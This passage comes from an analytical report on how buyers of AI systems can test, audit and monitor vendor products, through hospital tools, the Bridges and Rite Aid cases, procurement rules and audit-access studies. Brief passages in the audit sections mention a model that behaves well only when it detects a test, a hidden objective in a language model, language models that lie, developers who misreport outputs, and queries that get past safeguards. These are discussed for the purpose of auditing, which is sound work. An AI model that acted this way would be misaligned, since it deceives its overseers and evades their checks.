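| Deteriorated after an alert | 60 | 30 |
| Deteriorated without an alert | 40 | 40 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 15% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 43% |

The tool appears to have become much worse, although its predictions are as good as before and 30 patients have benefited. If the vendor retrains it on the new data, it may classify these patients as low-risk and stop flagging them. A tool can also appear better than it is, for example when sepsis alerts prompt the tests that researchers later use to count cases.

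A hospital can reduce the problem by tracking things that treatment affects less, such as the tool's inputs and the number of patients who deteriorate without an alert. In the table, that number stays at 40, so a rise in it would be a better warning than a fall in sensitivity, provided the mix of patients has not changed. Doctors can also read a random sample of notes up to the time of the score, without seeing the score, and judge how much danger each patient was in.

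The cleanest way to test the tool is to withhold its alerts from a small random group of patients and compare its predictions with their outcomes. Withholding a useful warning could injure someone, so the test is defensible only while the hospital does not know whether the alerts help, and an ethics committee should approve it first.

### Who acts, and when to switch a tool off

Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute, wants health systems to define who owns the risks of each clinical AI tool throughout its life. That person needs the authority to suspend the tool the same day, because a committee that meets every quarter would act on a warning too late. The Joint Commission and CHAI also want a two-way channel between the vendor and whoever monitors the tool, so that the hospital hears about updates and the vendor hears about faults.

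CHAI advises hospitals to set the criteria for retiring a tool in advance. Some events justify suspending it immediately, such as a broken data feed, an unannounced version change or a serious injury the tool may have caused. A gradual decline usually allows time to adjust the threshold or retrain the model. If the tool still falls below the limits the hospital set before buying it, the hospital should retire it.

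Stopping the use of an AI tool also carries risk. Nurses who have relied on triage software for three years may be out of practice at working without it, and other systems may depend on its output. The hospital should rehearse working without the tool, and it needs an exit clause so that it can drop a bad product before a long contract ends.

### The dispute over shared laboratories

Much of this work is the same at every hospital. Palmieri and colleagues argue that it would be more rational for one authoritative body to do most of it once, just as hospitals rely on state licensing boards instead of examining each doctor from scratch. No such body exists for AI. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, concentrates its enforcement on AI that works without a physician in the loop, and would need a much larger budget to cover the rest.

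CHAI proposed to fill the gap with assurance laboratories, private organisations that would vet algorithms for hospitals. The Biden administration was sympathetic to the idea, but the Trump administration opposes it. Critics fear that CHAI, which has many industry members, could entrench the dominant vendors and act as an unelected regulator. A start-up with a better product may be unable to afford a test that a large company can easily pay for. Companies that help to write the test may also favour measures on which their own products do well.

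The fear is reasonable, but it is more about who controls the laboratories than about shared testing. Several competing laboratories could publish their methods and full results, and hospitals could remain free to buy products that none of them had tested. Vendors should not be able to choose the patients for the test or suppress a bad result.

Laboratory testing also has limits. It could establish which model a product contains, whether the vendor's figures include scores from after treatment began, and whether an update changed the output, but not how well the tool will work at a particular hospital, since the performance of both versions of Epic's sepsis model varied between sites. Shared testing could save small hospitals a good deal of money, but each would still need a local check.

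Under the schemes that have gone ahead, the Joint Commission certifies a hospital's processes and the College of Radiology will assess facilities. A small hospital can now have an outsider inspect its AI committee, but it still has no independent body to test the product the committee is about to buy.

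## Bridges v South Wales Police: how much a buyer can inspect

As long as no independent body tests AI products, a buyer can check only what the vendor lets it see. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal for England and Wales considered what a public body must do when the vendor keeps important details confidential.

South Wales Police had a licence for NeoFace Watch, facial recognition software made by NEC, and used it at about 50 public events between May 2017 and April 2019. Officers mounted cameras on vans and poles. The software turned each passing face into a set of measurements, compared them with those of 400 to 800 people on a police watchlist, and raised an alert if two faces were similar enough. An officer then looked at both images before anyone approached the person. The system may have scanned 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018. Nearly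 all belonged to people of no interest to the police, and the software deleted those scans at once.

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said he had been within ten feet of a police van on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and near another at a protest three months later. He was not on a watchlist. He asked for judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body has acted lawfully. He lost in 2019 but won on appeal in August 2020, on three of his five grounds. Tomlinson (2020), in *Use of Automatic Facial Recognition Technology Unlawful*, calls this the first successful legal challenge to the technology.

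Two of the three grounds concerned privacy. Officers had too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to put on a watchlist, so the interference with Bridges's private life was not "in accordance with the law". The force's data protection assessment was also deficient, because the force had assumed that the cameras did not interfere with the right to a private life. But the judges thought the interference was proportionate, since the potential benefits were great and the effect on Bridges was minor. The force could fix both privacy faults by writing clearer rules and a better assessment, without learning anything more about NEC's software.

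### The duty to find out

The third ground did depend on what the force knew about the software. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. An authority must consider how a policy may affect people of different races and sexes before adopting it, and must keep doing so afterwards. It must take reasonable steps to get any relevant information it lacks, and it cannot delegate the duty.

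The lower court had rejected this ground because nothing suggested that the software was biased. The appeal judges replied that this "put the cart before the horse", since the duty is meant to stop an authority from overlooking such a problem. According to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020), there was no clear evidence of actual bias. But Bridges had to show only that the force had not made proper enquiries, whereas a patient suing in negligence would have to prove an injury. However, he received a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully rather than damages.

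The force pointed out that a person always checked an alert before anyone acted on it. The judges answered that people also misidentify strangers, and that the force could not learn from a human check whether its software was biased. The force then relied on figures from Police Constable Dominic Edgell, who had reviewed 290 alerts.

| | Alerts | Correct | False | Share of alerts that were false |
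|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 | 124 | 66% |
| Women | 102 | 18 | 84 | 82% |

Edgell saw no bias in these figures. A number of the false alerts for women were matches to mainly two people on the watchlist, whose features were so generic that they resembled many others. He also found that 98.5% of the people who triggered false alerts were "white north European", almost the same share as for correct alerts.

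The Court of Appeal held that this did not answer the complaint, because Edgell could not know who had walked past without triggering an alert. Only about three of the 208 false alerts involved people outside his "white north European" category. If such people made up 0.5% of the crowd, they triggered about three times as many false alerts as expected from their numbers, but if they made up 5%, they triggered fewer than a third as many as expected. The software had deleted the images that would have settled the matter, which protected people's privacy but meant the force needed a separate test for bias.

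Paul Roberts, who worked for an NEC subsidiary, said that the software's training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but that its exact makeup, scale and sources were commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, replied that neither he nor the police could assess bias without knowing who was in the data.

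The judges found the force in breach without choosing between the two experts, because the force had never tried to establish, through its own checks or "independent verification", that NEC's product was free of unacceptable bias. The force had obtained Roberts's statement only after Bridges sued. NEC's wish for secrecy might be understandable, but neither that nor the fact that the project was a trial discharged the force's duty.

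This is stricter than *Johnson*, under which an American hospital could argue that it asked and the vendor refused. If a vendor refuses a British public authority, the authority has to find another way to check the product, or it risks breaching the equality duty by using it. The duty covers NHS hospitals as well as the police, but not normally private shops or employers.

### What the police could have tested

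The court did not say the force had to obtain the training data. Jain treated statistics about the data as the minimum for confirming bias, but a buyer can also measure errors directly. The force could have recruited volunteers of known sex and ethnicity, had them walk past a camera, and counted how often the software matched them with people on a watchlist. Balanced training data makes equal error rates more likely but doesn't guarantee them. The data is more useful for explaining a difference in error rates that a test has found.

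The test would have to be large, because false alerts are rare. The force's own procedure, published in November 2018, said that they should not exceed 1 in 1,000. To be 95% confident that a group's rate is below that limit, the force would need enough volunteers from the group, with no false alerts among them, to satisfy

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives n of about 3,000. It would also need to try several watchlists, since one generic face can cause many errors, and to check separately how often the software missed people who really were on the list. That is a lot for one police force, but several forces could share the work.

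### Seven kinds of access

A buyer can ask for anything from a completed questionnaire to an inspection of the vendor's offices. A buyer would probably miss each fault in the last column of the table if they had only the kinds of access in the rows above that fault.

| Access | What the buyer can learn | What may stay hidden | A fault it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The vendor's account of the product's purpose, limits and suppliers | Whether the answers are true | The vendor never intended the product for children |
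| Documents, such as full test reports and complaints | How the vendor calculated its figures, and which faults it knows about | How the product performs on the buyer's own cases | The accuracy figure for a sepsis tool includes alerts from after treatment began |
| Test account | The product's answers to cases the buyer chooses | How staff will use it, and errors on cases nobody tried | The product makes many more errors with the buyer's older patients |
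| Outputs and logs from real use | What the system and the staff did, and when | People the system never recorded, and why it gave a particular answer | Recruiters use a filter to exclude older applicants |
| Training data | Which examples and labels the model learned from | What the model made of them | The vendor tested the model on cases it had already seen in training |
| The model itself | The internal calculations behind each answer | How the company tests and updates the product | The model behaves well only when it detects a test |
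| Examiner on site | Staff's explanations, internal messages and unpublished results | Whatever the vendor and examiner agree to leave out | The vendor ran ten tests and published the best one |

More intrusive access does not always reveal more. An expert could study a recruitment model for months without discovering that the buyer's own staff were filtering out older people. A buyer should therefore first identify the faults that could do the most harm, then ask for the access needed to find them.

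Sometimes an inspector needs deep access to find a problem. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe an exercise in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a language model. A team with the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) found it, but a team that could only send the model questions did not. Even an on-site inspection can be limited. Three researchers who investigated a security breach by OpenAI's agents had six days at the company's offices and seven agreed questions, and they could not query the main model involved.

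### The FactSheet for US local governments

The least demanding check for a buyer is a questionnaire, and American local governments have a standard one. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, asks vendors to complete an AI FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions and keeps a searchable public registry of the answers. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, April 2026) reports on 39 completed FactSheets and interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from government. Two researchers scored the FactSheets from 1 to 3 on several topics, using criteria from an outside policy group.

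Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods". Twenty-one vendors reported no performance results, and most of these mentioned a measure such as accuracy but gave no number. Another vendor claimed 90% accuracy based on internal testing, which is of little use to a buyer without a description of the test cases. Some described performance as time saved, such as a 70% to 90% cut in report-writing time.

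The interviews help explain the gaps. Vendors expected competitors to obtain their answers through public-records laws, and one said of its methods, "that's our edge". Many had built their products on another company's model and did not know what data it had used. Several treated the registry as a place to advertise. Buyers did not always press for detail, and one city official wanted to know whether a product solved the problem, not how it worked. The coalition mainly checks that the answers are complete and leaves each government to judge their quality.

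Kuehnert and colleagues recommend treating the FactSheet as the start of a conversation, followed by audits, pilots or tests. That seems right. The findings may make vendors in general look better than they are, because the vendors studied had chosen to deal with a coalition that cares about AI governance. A private hospital might get fuller answers to the same questions, since it can promise confidentiality and a city often cannot.

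### What a buyer's own records can show

A buyer already holds some of the best evidence. Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, finds candidates for employers by searching TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026), published in August, reports an audit of this process using about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Galdón-Clavell works at Eticas, a company that does such audits.

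Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that is not statistically significant. Galdón-Clavell then compared how often women and men reached the shortlist for different kinds of job, dividing the women's rate by the men's. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
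|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women did about as well as men for low-paid and part-time jobs but worse for better jobs. The records also contained nobody aged 55 or over, although that group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Older people may not have registered, staff may have filtered them out, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data.

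The audit could not establish what caused the differences. TalentClue did not disclose how it matches and ranks candidates, and the agency had no record of the candidates the platform left out of its results. But the agency had not recorded its staff's searches either, even though the platform let them filter by sex and age. The data also lacked candidates' qualifications and experience, which might explain some of the gap.

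TalentClue's secrecy was therefore only part of the problem. The agency could log every search without learning anything confidential. With a test account, it could also enter pairs of invented candidates who differed only in sex and see which the platform ranked higher. It would need to repeat such checks, because audits in different years could have given very different impressions. Between 2017 and 2022, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points to 1.3, while the overall shortlisting rate roughly halved.

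### Correcting a sealed model from outside

A buyer that finds bias but cannot alter the model may try to adjust its outputs instead. *Fairness Theatre*, a September study by McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), tested six such corrections using records from a public college in Ontario. The college has software that predicts which new students are at risk of not finishing, so that advisers can offer help early. The researchers could not experiment on that system, so they built a replica from a set of 168,550 student records. They treated the replica as sealed, so that no correction could inspect or retrain it, and measured the results on 42,138 students whose records they had held back.

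Before any correction, the replica predicted success for 92% of international students and 76% of domestic ones. Two of the corrections widened this gap because they favoured the smaller group, in this case international students, on the assumption that it was disadvantaged. One changed 706 predictions, all for international students. The share of struggling international students who were wrongly predicted to succeed rose from 56% to 77%, and advisers would not have contacted these students.

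Another correction was meant to make the system equally good at recognising men and women who would succeed. It did this by predicting success for more than 90% of both. The share of struggling students it missed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men. A manager who watched only the chosen fairness measure would have seen an improvement, a problem McConvey and colleagues call fairness theatre.

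Lack of access explains only some of these failures. The researchers had coded the corrections to treat the smaller group as disadvantaged, and a college could see from its own scores that international students already had the higher predicted success rate. When the researchers instead favoured the group with the lower rate, one correction cut the gap from 16 percentage points to about 9 but missed more struggling domestic students, and the other changed nothing. The exact figures may differ for a real vendor's model, but buyers still have good reason to count who gains and who loses from a correction before adopting it.

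McConvey and colleagues also cite earlier research in which audit rights proved useless in practice, because the systems were too complex for the buyer to audit or the vendor would not cooperate. A contract has to specify what an examiner may see, and the buyer needs the money and expertise to carry out an audit.

### How much access an audit needs

In November, Goyal and colleagues measured how much extra access improves an audit, compared with extra data or computing power. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the audited model it could access.

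One task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups on average, using 1,650 small models built for the purpose. For all but the smallest auditors, more questions reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Simple statistics explain why. If a model approves a share p of one group and q of the other, and the auditor tests n people from each, the estimated difference has a standard error of

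√(p(1 − p) ÷ n + q(1 − q) ÷ n)

When p and q are both near one half, this is 10 percentage points with 50 people per group and 1 point with 5,000. The answers already contain the information the auditor needs, so the main limit is the number of answers.

The results were very different when the auditor had to detect cheating by a developer who sometimes reported the model's answer to a different question from the one asked. Auditors that saw only the final answers scored an AUC of about 0.50, no better than chance, however many questions they asked. Their AUC rose by 0.08 on average when they could also see the raw score behind each answer, and by about another 0.11 when they could see the model's internal layers. A test account therefore gives a buyer little protection against a vendor determined to deceive.

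The last task was to detect lies by four language models. Auditors without access to the models' internal layers reached an average AUC of 0.90 after training on 3,000 examples. Auditors with access to one internal layer reached 0.92 with 100 examples and 0.98 with 3,000. Auditors with full access scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but averaged only 0.67 on other kinds, so a buyer should not assume that a lie detector will catch deception it was not trained to find.

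The findings support testing outputs in a case like *Bridges*, where the concern was bias and nobody accused NEC of cheating. They are only a rough guide, because the models in the first two tasks were tiny and used artificial data, and the experiment did not include access to training data. The bias task also compared the models' answers for two groups without checking whether they were correct. To compare error rates, a buyer needs to know the correct answer for each case, such as who had sepsis, and a vendor can rarely supply that for the buyer's own patients.

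### Vendors' objections and the replies

Vendors have good reasons to limit access. A rival that learned where NEC got its photographs could assemble a similar collection. Even a test account carries some risk, because researchers have used ordinary question-and-answer access to work out a model's characteristics, extract its training data and train cheaper copies. Attackers can use the same access to find questions that get past a model's safeguards. Training data may also contain personal records, and a company that trained its tool on one hospital's patient records may have no right to show them to another hospital.

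A secure test environment meets many of these objections. The examiner works on a computer that the vendor or a neutral party controls, runs the agreed tests and takes away only the results. In *Bridges*, an expert could have counted the faces in NEC's training data by sex and ethnicity and reported only the totals. A competitor would have learned little from these, particularly as Roberts had already disclosed the rough balance between the sexes. The examiner must also be able to confirm that the model in the secure environment is the one on sale, for example by running the same cases through both and comparing the results.

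Confidentiality terms can protect technical details that the examiner has to see, but they should not cover evidence of danger. A hospital that discovers its triage software misses heart attacks in women needs to be free to tell other hospitals and the regulator. Public-records laws may prevent a public body from promising secrecy. It could instead appoint an outside expert to examine the details and report only conclusions, although it would then depend on the expert's judgement.

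A vendor with many customers can fairly complain about the burden of repeated audits. If each of the 95 organisations using version 2 of Epic's sepsis model in 2025 had wanted a one-week inspection, Epic would have had to host them for nearly two years. Buyers could instead jointly appoint one examiner and share the full report. The Court of Appeal mentioned independent verification as one way for a force to satisfy itself, so a shared audit could presumably count. Each force would still have to read the report and decide whether it applied to its own cameras and watchlists, because it cannot delegate the duty. The buyers would also have to renew the audit, since NEC typically releases a new version of its algorithm every year.

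If the vendor still refuses, the buyer can offer to accept less of one kind of access in exchange for more of another, as Goyal and colleagues suggest. A vendor might well prefer providing 10,000 free test cases to opening its training data. The buyer may lose little by agreeing if the question is about bias. If the worry is that the vendor is manipulating the results, extra test cases are a poor substitute, and a buyer who cannot get deeper access should be ready to choose another product.

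A vendor that has built its product on another developer's model cannot show a hospital the data used to train that model. The hospital would also need the developer's agreement, and it has the most leverage to insist on that before it signs the contract.

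## Rite Aid: a retailer sanctioned for not checking its vendor's system

In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2023), the US consumer protection agency, filed a court complaint against Rite Aid, then the country's third-largest drugstore chain. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had taken facial recognition software from two vendors without asking either for evidence that it worked. Unlike South Wales Police, Rite Aid also kept no reliable count of false alerts, according to the complaint. Rite Aid settled at once and accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition.

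### From a photograph to a confrontation

Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid used the software in hundreds of stores to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. Its watchlist had pictures of at least tens of thousands of these people. Most of the pictures came from security cameras and employees' phones, and a few from the police or news reports. Rite Aid trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible" and generally kept the pictures indefinitely.

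The software compared every customer's face with the watchlist and gave each possible match a confidence score. If the score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, employees received an alert on their phones with both pictures and an instruction. They generally did not see the score, so a doubtful match looked the same as a strong one. The most common instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused.

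A longer watchlist produces more false matches. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every ten million comparisons. A store with 1,000 customers a day and 20,000 people on its watchlist makes 20 million comparisons a day, so it gets about two false alerts a day. With 600 people on the list, roughly as many as the Welsh police used, it would get one about every 17 days.

Employees followed customers, searched them, accused them of theft in front of their families and ordered them out before they could buy medicine. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. In another store, employees called the police about a Black woman after the software matched her with a picture they described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Having a person look at each alert was evidently a weak safeguard. When told only to observe a customer or offer help, employees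 recorded asking the customer to leave more often than observing them.

### Where the false matches fell

Employees recorded thousands of false matches between December 2019 and July 2020. In the same period, the software produced more than 5,000 alerts in stores over 100 miles from the store that had added the person to the watchlist. One picture set off more than 900 alerts at over 130 stores in five days.

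A store in the Bronx added another picture in May 2020. By July it had caused over 1,000 alerts, nearly 5% of the system's total for the period, and more than 99% of them were in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these alerts, and in each of those cases they marked the match as bad. Rite Aid could have found this picture without access to the vendor's software by listing the entries with the most alerts each week.

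About 80% of all Rite Aid stores were in areas where white people were the largest racial group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where another group was the largest. Alerts in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group were more likely to have low confidence scores, and low-scoring alerts were more often wrong. The FTC found a similar pattern for watchlist entries with typically female names.

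This evidence of bias is indirect, because neighbourhoods and names are only rough guides to the race or sex of the people who set off alerts. Worse cameras or lighting in some stores might also explain part of the difference in scores. Rite Aid had no better measurement because it had never checked whether accuracy varied by race or sex.

### Five failures, from purchase to daily use

The FTC's main allegations follow the life of the system:

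1. **No test before use.** Rite Aid did not ask its original vendor whether anyone had tested the software for accuracy. It tried the software in a few stores before expanding, but did not measure the rate of false matches there. This was a failure of selection.

2. **Reliance on vendors that disclaimed accuracy.** The original vendor's contract made "no representations or warranties" about accuracy and disclaimed responsibility for misidentification. Rite Aid later changed vendors and again obtained no test results. The replacement's alerts warned that a match was only "probable". This too was a failure of selection.

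3. **Poor pictures.** Rite Aid's rules called for even lighting and a face turned to the camera, but employees regularly added blurred or dark pictures. Choosing a camera that worked badly at night was a matter of selection. Letting employees keep breaking the picture rules was a failure of monitoring.

4. **No tracking of false matches.** The original system had no way to record what happened after an alert. The replacement did, but employees left about two-thirds of alerts without a recorded outcome, and Rite Aid did not enforce its rule that they fill one in. This was a failure of monitoring.

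5. **Little training.** Employees were supposed to receive one or two hours of training, mostly on how to operate the system. Rite Aid rarely checked that they had, and it never taught them how to compare two faces. Training belongs to the preparation for using a system, but ignoring the errors of untrained staff was a failure of monitoring.

The disclaimer left Rite Aid with no promise of accuracy to rely on, which gave it more reason to test the software itself. Software companies often include such terms, so the disclaimer alone did not prove that the software was bad. The change of vendor is harder to excuse, because by then Rite Aid knew or should have known that false matches were common.

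The missing records also made it impossible to work out how often the software was wrong. Suppose a store receives 3,000 alerts, records an outcome for 1,000 and marks 300 of those as bad matches. The share of false alerts could be anywhere from 10%, if all the unrecorded matches were correct, to 77%, if they were all wrong.

### How poor checking became an unfair practice

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. It does not mention AI or vendors. A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

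- it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury;
- benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The FTC argued that false accusations, searches and lost access to medicine were substantial injuries. Customers could hardly avoid these injuries, because Rite Aid did not tell them about the system and ordered employees to keep it secret. The unfair practice was using facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to address the risk of false matches. This indirectly creates a duty to vet the software, since testing it before use is an obvious step.

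The weakest part of the complaint is its claim that the system's benefits did not outweigh the harm. The FTC asserted this in a single sentence and did not estimate how much theft the system prevented. Rite Aid could have contested the claim at trial, but it would have struggled to show that the benefits depended on using blurred pictures or keeping no record of errors.

Unlike section 411 of the Restatement, section 5 is not limited to physical harm. It also covers injury that is likely but has not yet happened.

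The FTC can enforce section 5 in its own name, so no injured customer had to sue. The agency did not have to trace one person's injury to one missing test. It could also proceed even though Rite Aid had filed for bankruptcy two months earlier, because the automatic halt to lawsuits against a bankrupt company does not cover a regulator's enforcement action. But the FTC asked for an injunction and made no specific request for compensation, so customers would have had to seek that through private lawsuits.

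### The earlier order on service providers

Rite Aid was already under an FTC order from 2010. According to the National Law Review's *FTC Settlement with Rite Aid Mandates AI System Assessment*, that case arose partly because the company had thrown patients' health information into ordinary rubbish. The order required Rite Aid to take reasonable steps to choose service providers that could protect personal information, to put safeguards into their contracts and to document its security programme.

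Rite Aid had given personal information to more than 420 providers since 2017. It often assessed them by telephone or in meetings and kept no supporting documents, even for some providers it considered high-risk. Many times, it left most of the eight standard questions on its assessment form unanswered. Outside assessors told the company about lapses in its vendor checks by January 2020 and again by January 2022.

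The 2010 order covered data security, so it did not require Rite Aid to test whether facial recognition worked. The FTC also did not specifically allege that the two facial recognition vendors were among the providers Rite Aid had failed to assess. The order mattered because missing paperwork alone violated it, so the FTC did not need to show that any provider was unsafe. When the agency demanded proof of the checks in December 2022, Rite Aid had none for many providers.

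### What the new order required before any future use

The 20-year settlement, reached in 2023, required Rite Aid to delete the photographs and any algorithms derived from them. After the five-year ban, it could use facial recognition again only under a detailed programme that also covered other biometric surveillance. The National Law Review counts about 40 technical requirements. Perkins Coie's *FTC Signals Tough Line in First AI Discrimination Case Under Section 5* (2024) and Zweifel-Keegan's *Biased AI systems face the music* describe the main ones. The table lists each of these with the general duty it makes specific and the evidence an inspector could ask to see.

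| General duty | Step in the order | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether the product works | Test its accuracy before use and at least once a year | A test report that predates the launch |
| Consider who could be hurt | Assess in writing the harm from wrong results, including differences by race, sex, age and disability | The assessment, with error rates for each group |
| Understand the product | Document how the vendor developed the algorithms and what data trained them | The vendor's technical documents |
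| Use it competently | Set picture standards and train operators every year | Rejected pictures and training records |
| Notice mistakes | Record wrong results, what employees did because of them and how the company put things right | The error log |
| Answer complaints | Acknowledge them within 7 days and reply in substance within 30 | Dated letters |

Rite Aid would also have had to notify people when it added them to a watchlist or acted against them because of a match. The FTC said in its guidance for businesses that the company would need "solid proof" of accuracy before using a system, and would have to shut it down if it had reason to believe errors were contributing to a risk of harm.

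These steps make it much easier to establish whether a buyer did its job, because an inspector can check whether a test report exists without deciding what a reasonable retailer would have done. But the order sets no maximum error rate, so Rite Aid would still have had to judge how many false accusations were too many. The steps also catch different faults. A yearly test could easily have missed the Bronx picture, which caused its 1,000 alerts within about ten weeks, but an error log would have caught it.

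The requirement to document the training data would have given Rite Aid a reason to refuse a vendor as secretive as NEC. But Perkins Coie note that the order did not appoint an independent assessor for the facial recognition programme, so Rite Aid would largely have assessed itself. Morrison Foerster's *The FTC Brings Algorithmic Bias into Sharp Focus* reports that Alvaro Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, called the order a "baseline" and warned that future offenders should expect an outside assessor.

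### A settlement with one company

No court ruled on whether the allegations were true. *Rite Aid banned from use of facial recognition in stores* (Zahn, 2023) reported that the company "fundamentally" disagreed with them. The Record reported Rite Aid's reply that the program was a limited pilot, which it had stopped before the FTC began investigating. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid stopped only when it learned that press coverage was imminent. These accounts of the timing could both be true, but the program lasted eight years, which is long for a pilot.

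The order binds only Rite Aid. If another retailer skips the same checks, the FTC must still prove that the practice is unfair or negotiate another settlement. But lawyers treat the case as a guide to what the agency expects. Perkins Coie concludes that companies using a vendor's technology share responsibility for its accuracy, and Morrison Foerster expects the reasoning to extend to software that screens job applicants.

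The BL:UF's *The FTC Banned Rite Aid From Using Facial Recognition for Five Years* reports that the company liquidated completely less than two years after the ban, so it never had the chance to show whether the new programme would work. Other shops still use facial recognition, which The Spokesman-Review's *About face* (2026) describes as virtually unregulated in Washington State.

### The FTC in 2025 and 2026

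The FTC's next major facial recognition case was against a seller. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision Technologies of claiming without adequate data that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and no racial or gender bias, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*. The FTC announced that the proposed settlement would bar the company from making such claims without competent and reliable testing. This helps buyers who ask for evidence, but it does little for those whose vendors make no claims, and Rite Aid's original vendor was careful to make none.

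The FTC has continued to use its unfairness power against companies that enable harm by others. *Remarks for Venable Ad Law Symposium* (Mufarrige, 2026), a speech by an FTC official, cites a $5 million settlement in June 2025 with Paddle, a payment company, over unfair payment processing that facilitated deceptive tech-support schemes. In January 2026 the FTC also asked a court to hold payment processors in contempt for violating a 2015 order. These cases are only loosely comparable to Rite Aid's, since neither involved a buyer that failed to test an AI product.

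The FTC's attention on AI has partly shifted. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement warning that companies may deceive consumers if they "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth, and they want the agency to concentrate on protecting consumers. If the FTC adopts the statement, a buyer that corrects bias in a product's results to satisfy state law may have to consider whether the correction could lead to a federal case.

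## Written rules for buyers: US federal agencies, banks, the EU and Colorado

Rite Aid received detailed instructions on what to check only after it had harmed its customers. The written rules for US federal agencies, banks, organisations in the European Union and businesses in Colorado are meant to apply before anything goes wrong. All four have changed since the start of 2025. The White House replaced its instructions to agencies, regulators loosened the guidance for banks, the EU postponed its main duties until December 2027, and Colorado repealed its law before it took effect.

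The rules are easiest to compare by applying them to one purchase. An organisation wants software that scores job or loan applicants from their applications, so that staff can concentrate on the highest scorers. The software may reject good applicants, most of whom will never know why. They also cannot sue under section 411, so rules like these matter more to them than to an injured patient.

### What federal agencies must check

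The main rules for federal agencies are in Vought (2025), *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a White House budget office memorandum (M-25-22). It covers contracts that agencies put out to tender from the end of September 2025, and later renewals of older contracts. It does not cover intelligence agencies, national security systems or common products that merely contain some AI, such as word processors.

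An agency first brings together staff from different departments to list the risks. It must also judge, as far as practicable, whether the system is likely to be "high-impact", meaning that its output is the main basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to things such as credit and employment. A tool that screens job applicants would normally qualify. The agency must test the competing products "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing one, and the contract must let it keep testing, for instance every quarter.

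M-25-22 sets no fine, but a companion memorandum, M-25-21, requires agencies to stop or pause any high-impact system that does not meet certain minimum practices, according to the National Law Review. Those practices include offering remedies or appeals to the people a decision affects. Agencies can grant waivers but must publish them with a justification.

M-25-22 is stricter about testing than about other contract terms. It only encourages agencies to set performance standards for new versions and suggests they consider asking for notice of new features. It has no term on logs, incident reports or indemnity.

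The General Services Administration (GSA), which sets up contracts that other agencies buy from, has filled some of these gaps with a standard clause. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause takes effect on 19 October 2026 as a "deviation", a policy that stands until GSA withdraws it or makes it a formal regulation. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause applies to government purchases of products in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data. It would cover an assistant that reads CVs, but not a conventional statistical scoring model.

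The GSA clause overrides any conflicting term in the vendor's standard contract. A private buyer rarely has the bargaining power to insist on such an override, but it can copy the clause's wording, as Zava (2026) recommends in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*.

### Testing before signature

A buyer should do its main testing before it signs the contract, when it can still walk away if it finds a fault, because even a month later it may have to keep paying for the faulty system.

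Suppose a vendor tells a lender that its tool rejects 10% of people who would repay. The lender tries it on old applications from customers who did repay, and it rejects 30% of them. The lender can refuse to buy, or ask for changes and test again. If it buys, it should write the agreed error rate and test method into the contract as a promise, which Rite Aid did not have from its original vendor.

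M-25-22 requires that independent evaluations under the contract use data that the agency has defined itself, that resembles real use and that the vendor cannot see. The same precaution makes sense before signing, because a vendor that knows the test cases can tune its product to them. An agency may let the vendor run a test instead, but must then watch closely and demand results detailed enough for someone else to verify.

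M-25-22 also forbids contract terms that would stop an agency from disclosing test results internally. A buyer that wants to be able to warn other organisations needs to ask for the right to disclose results externally as well.

### Logs and incident reports

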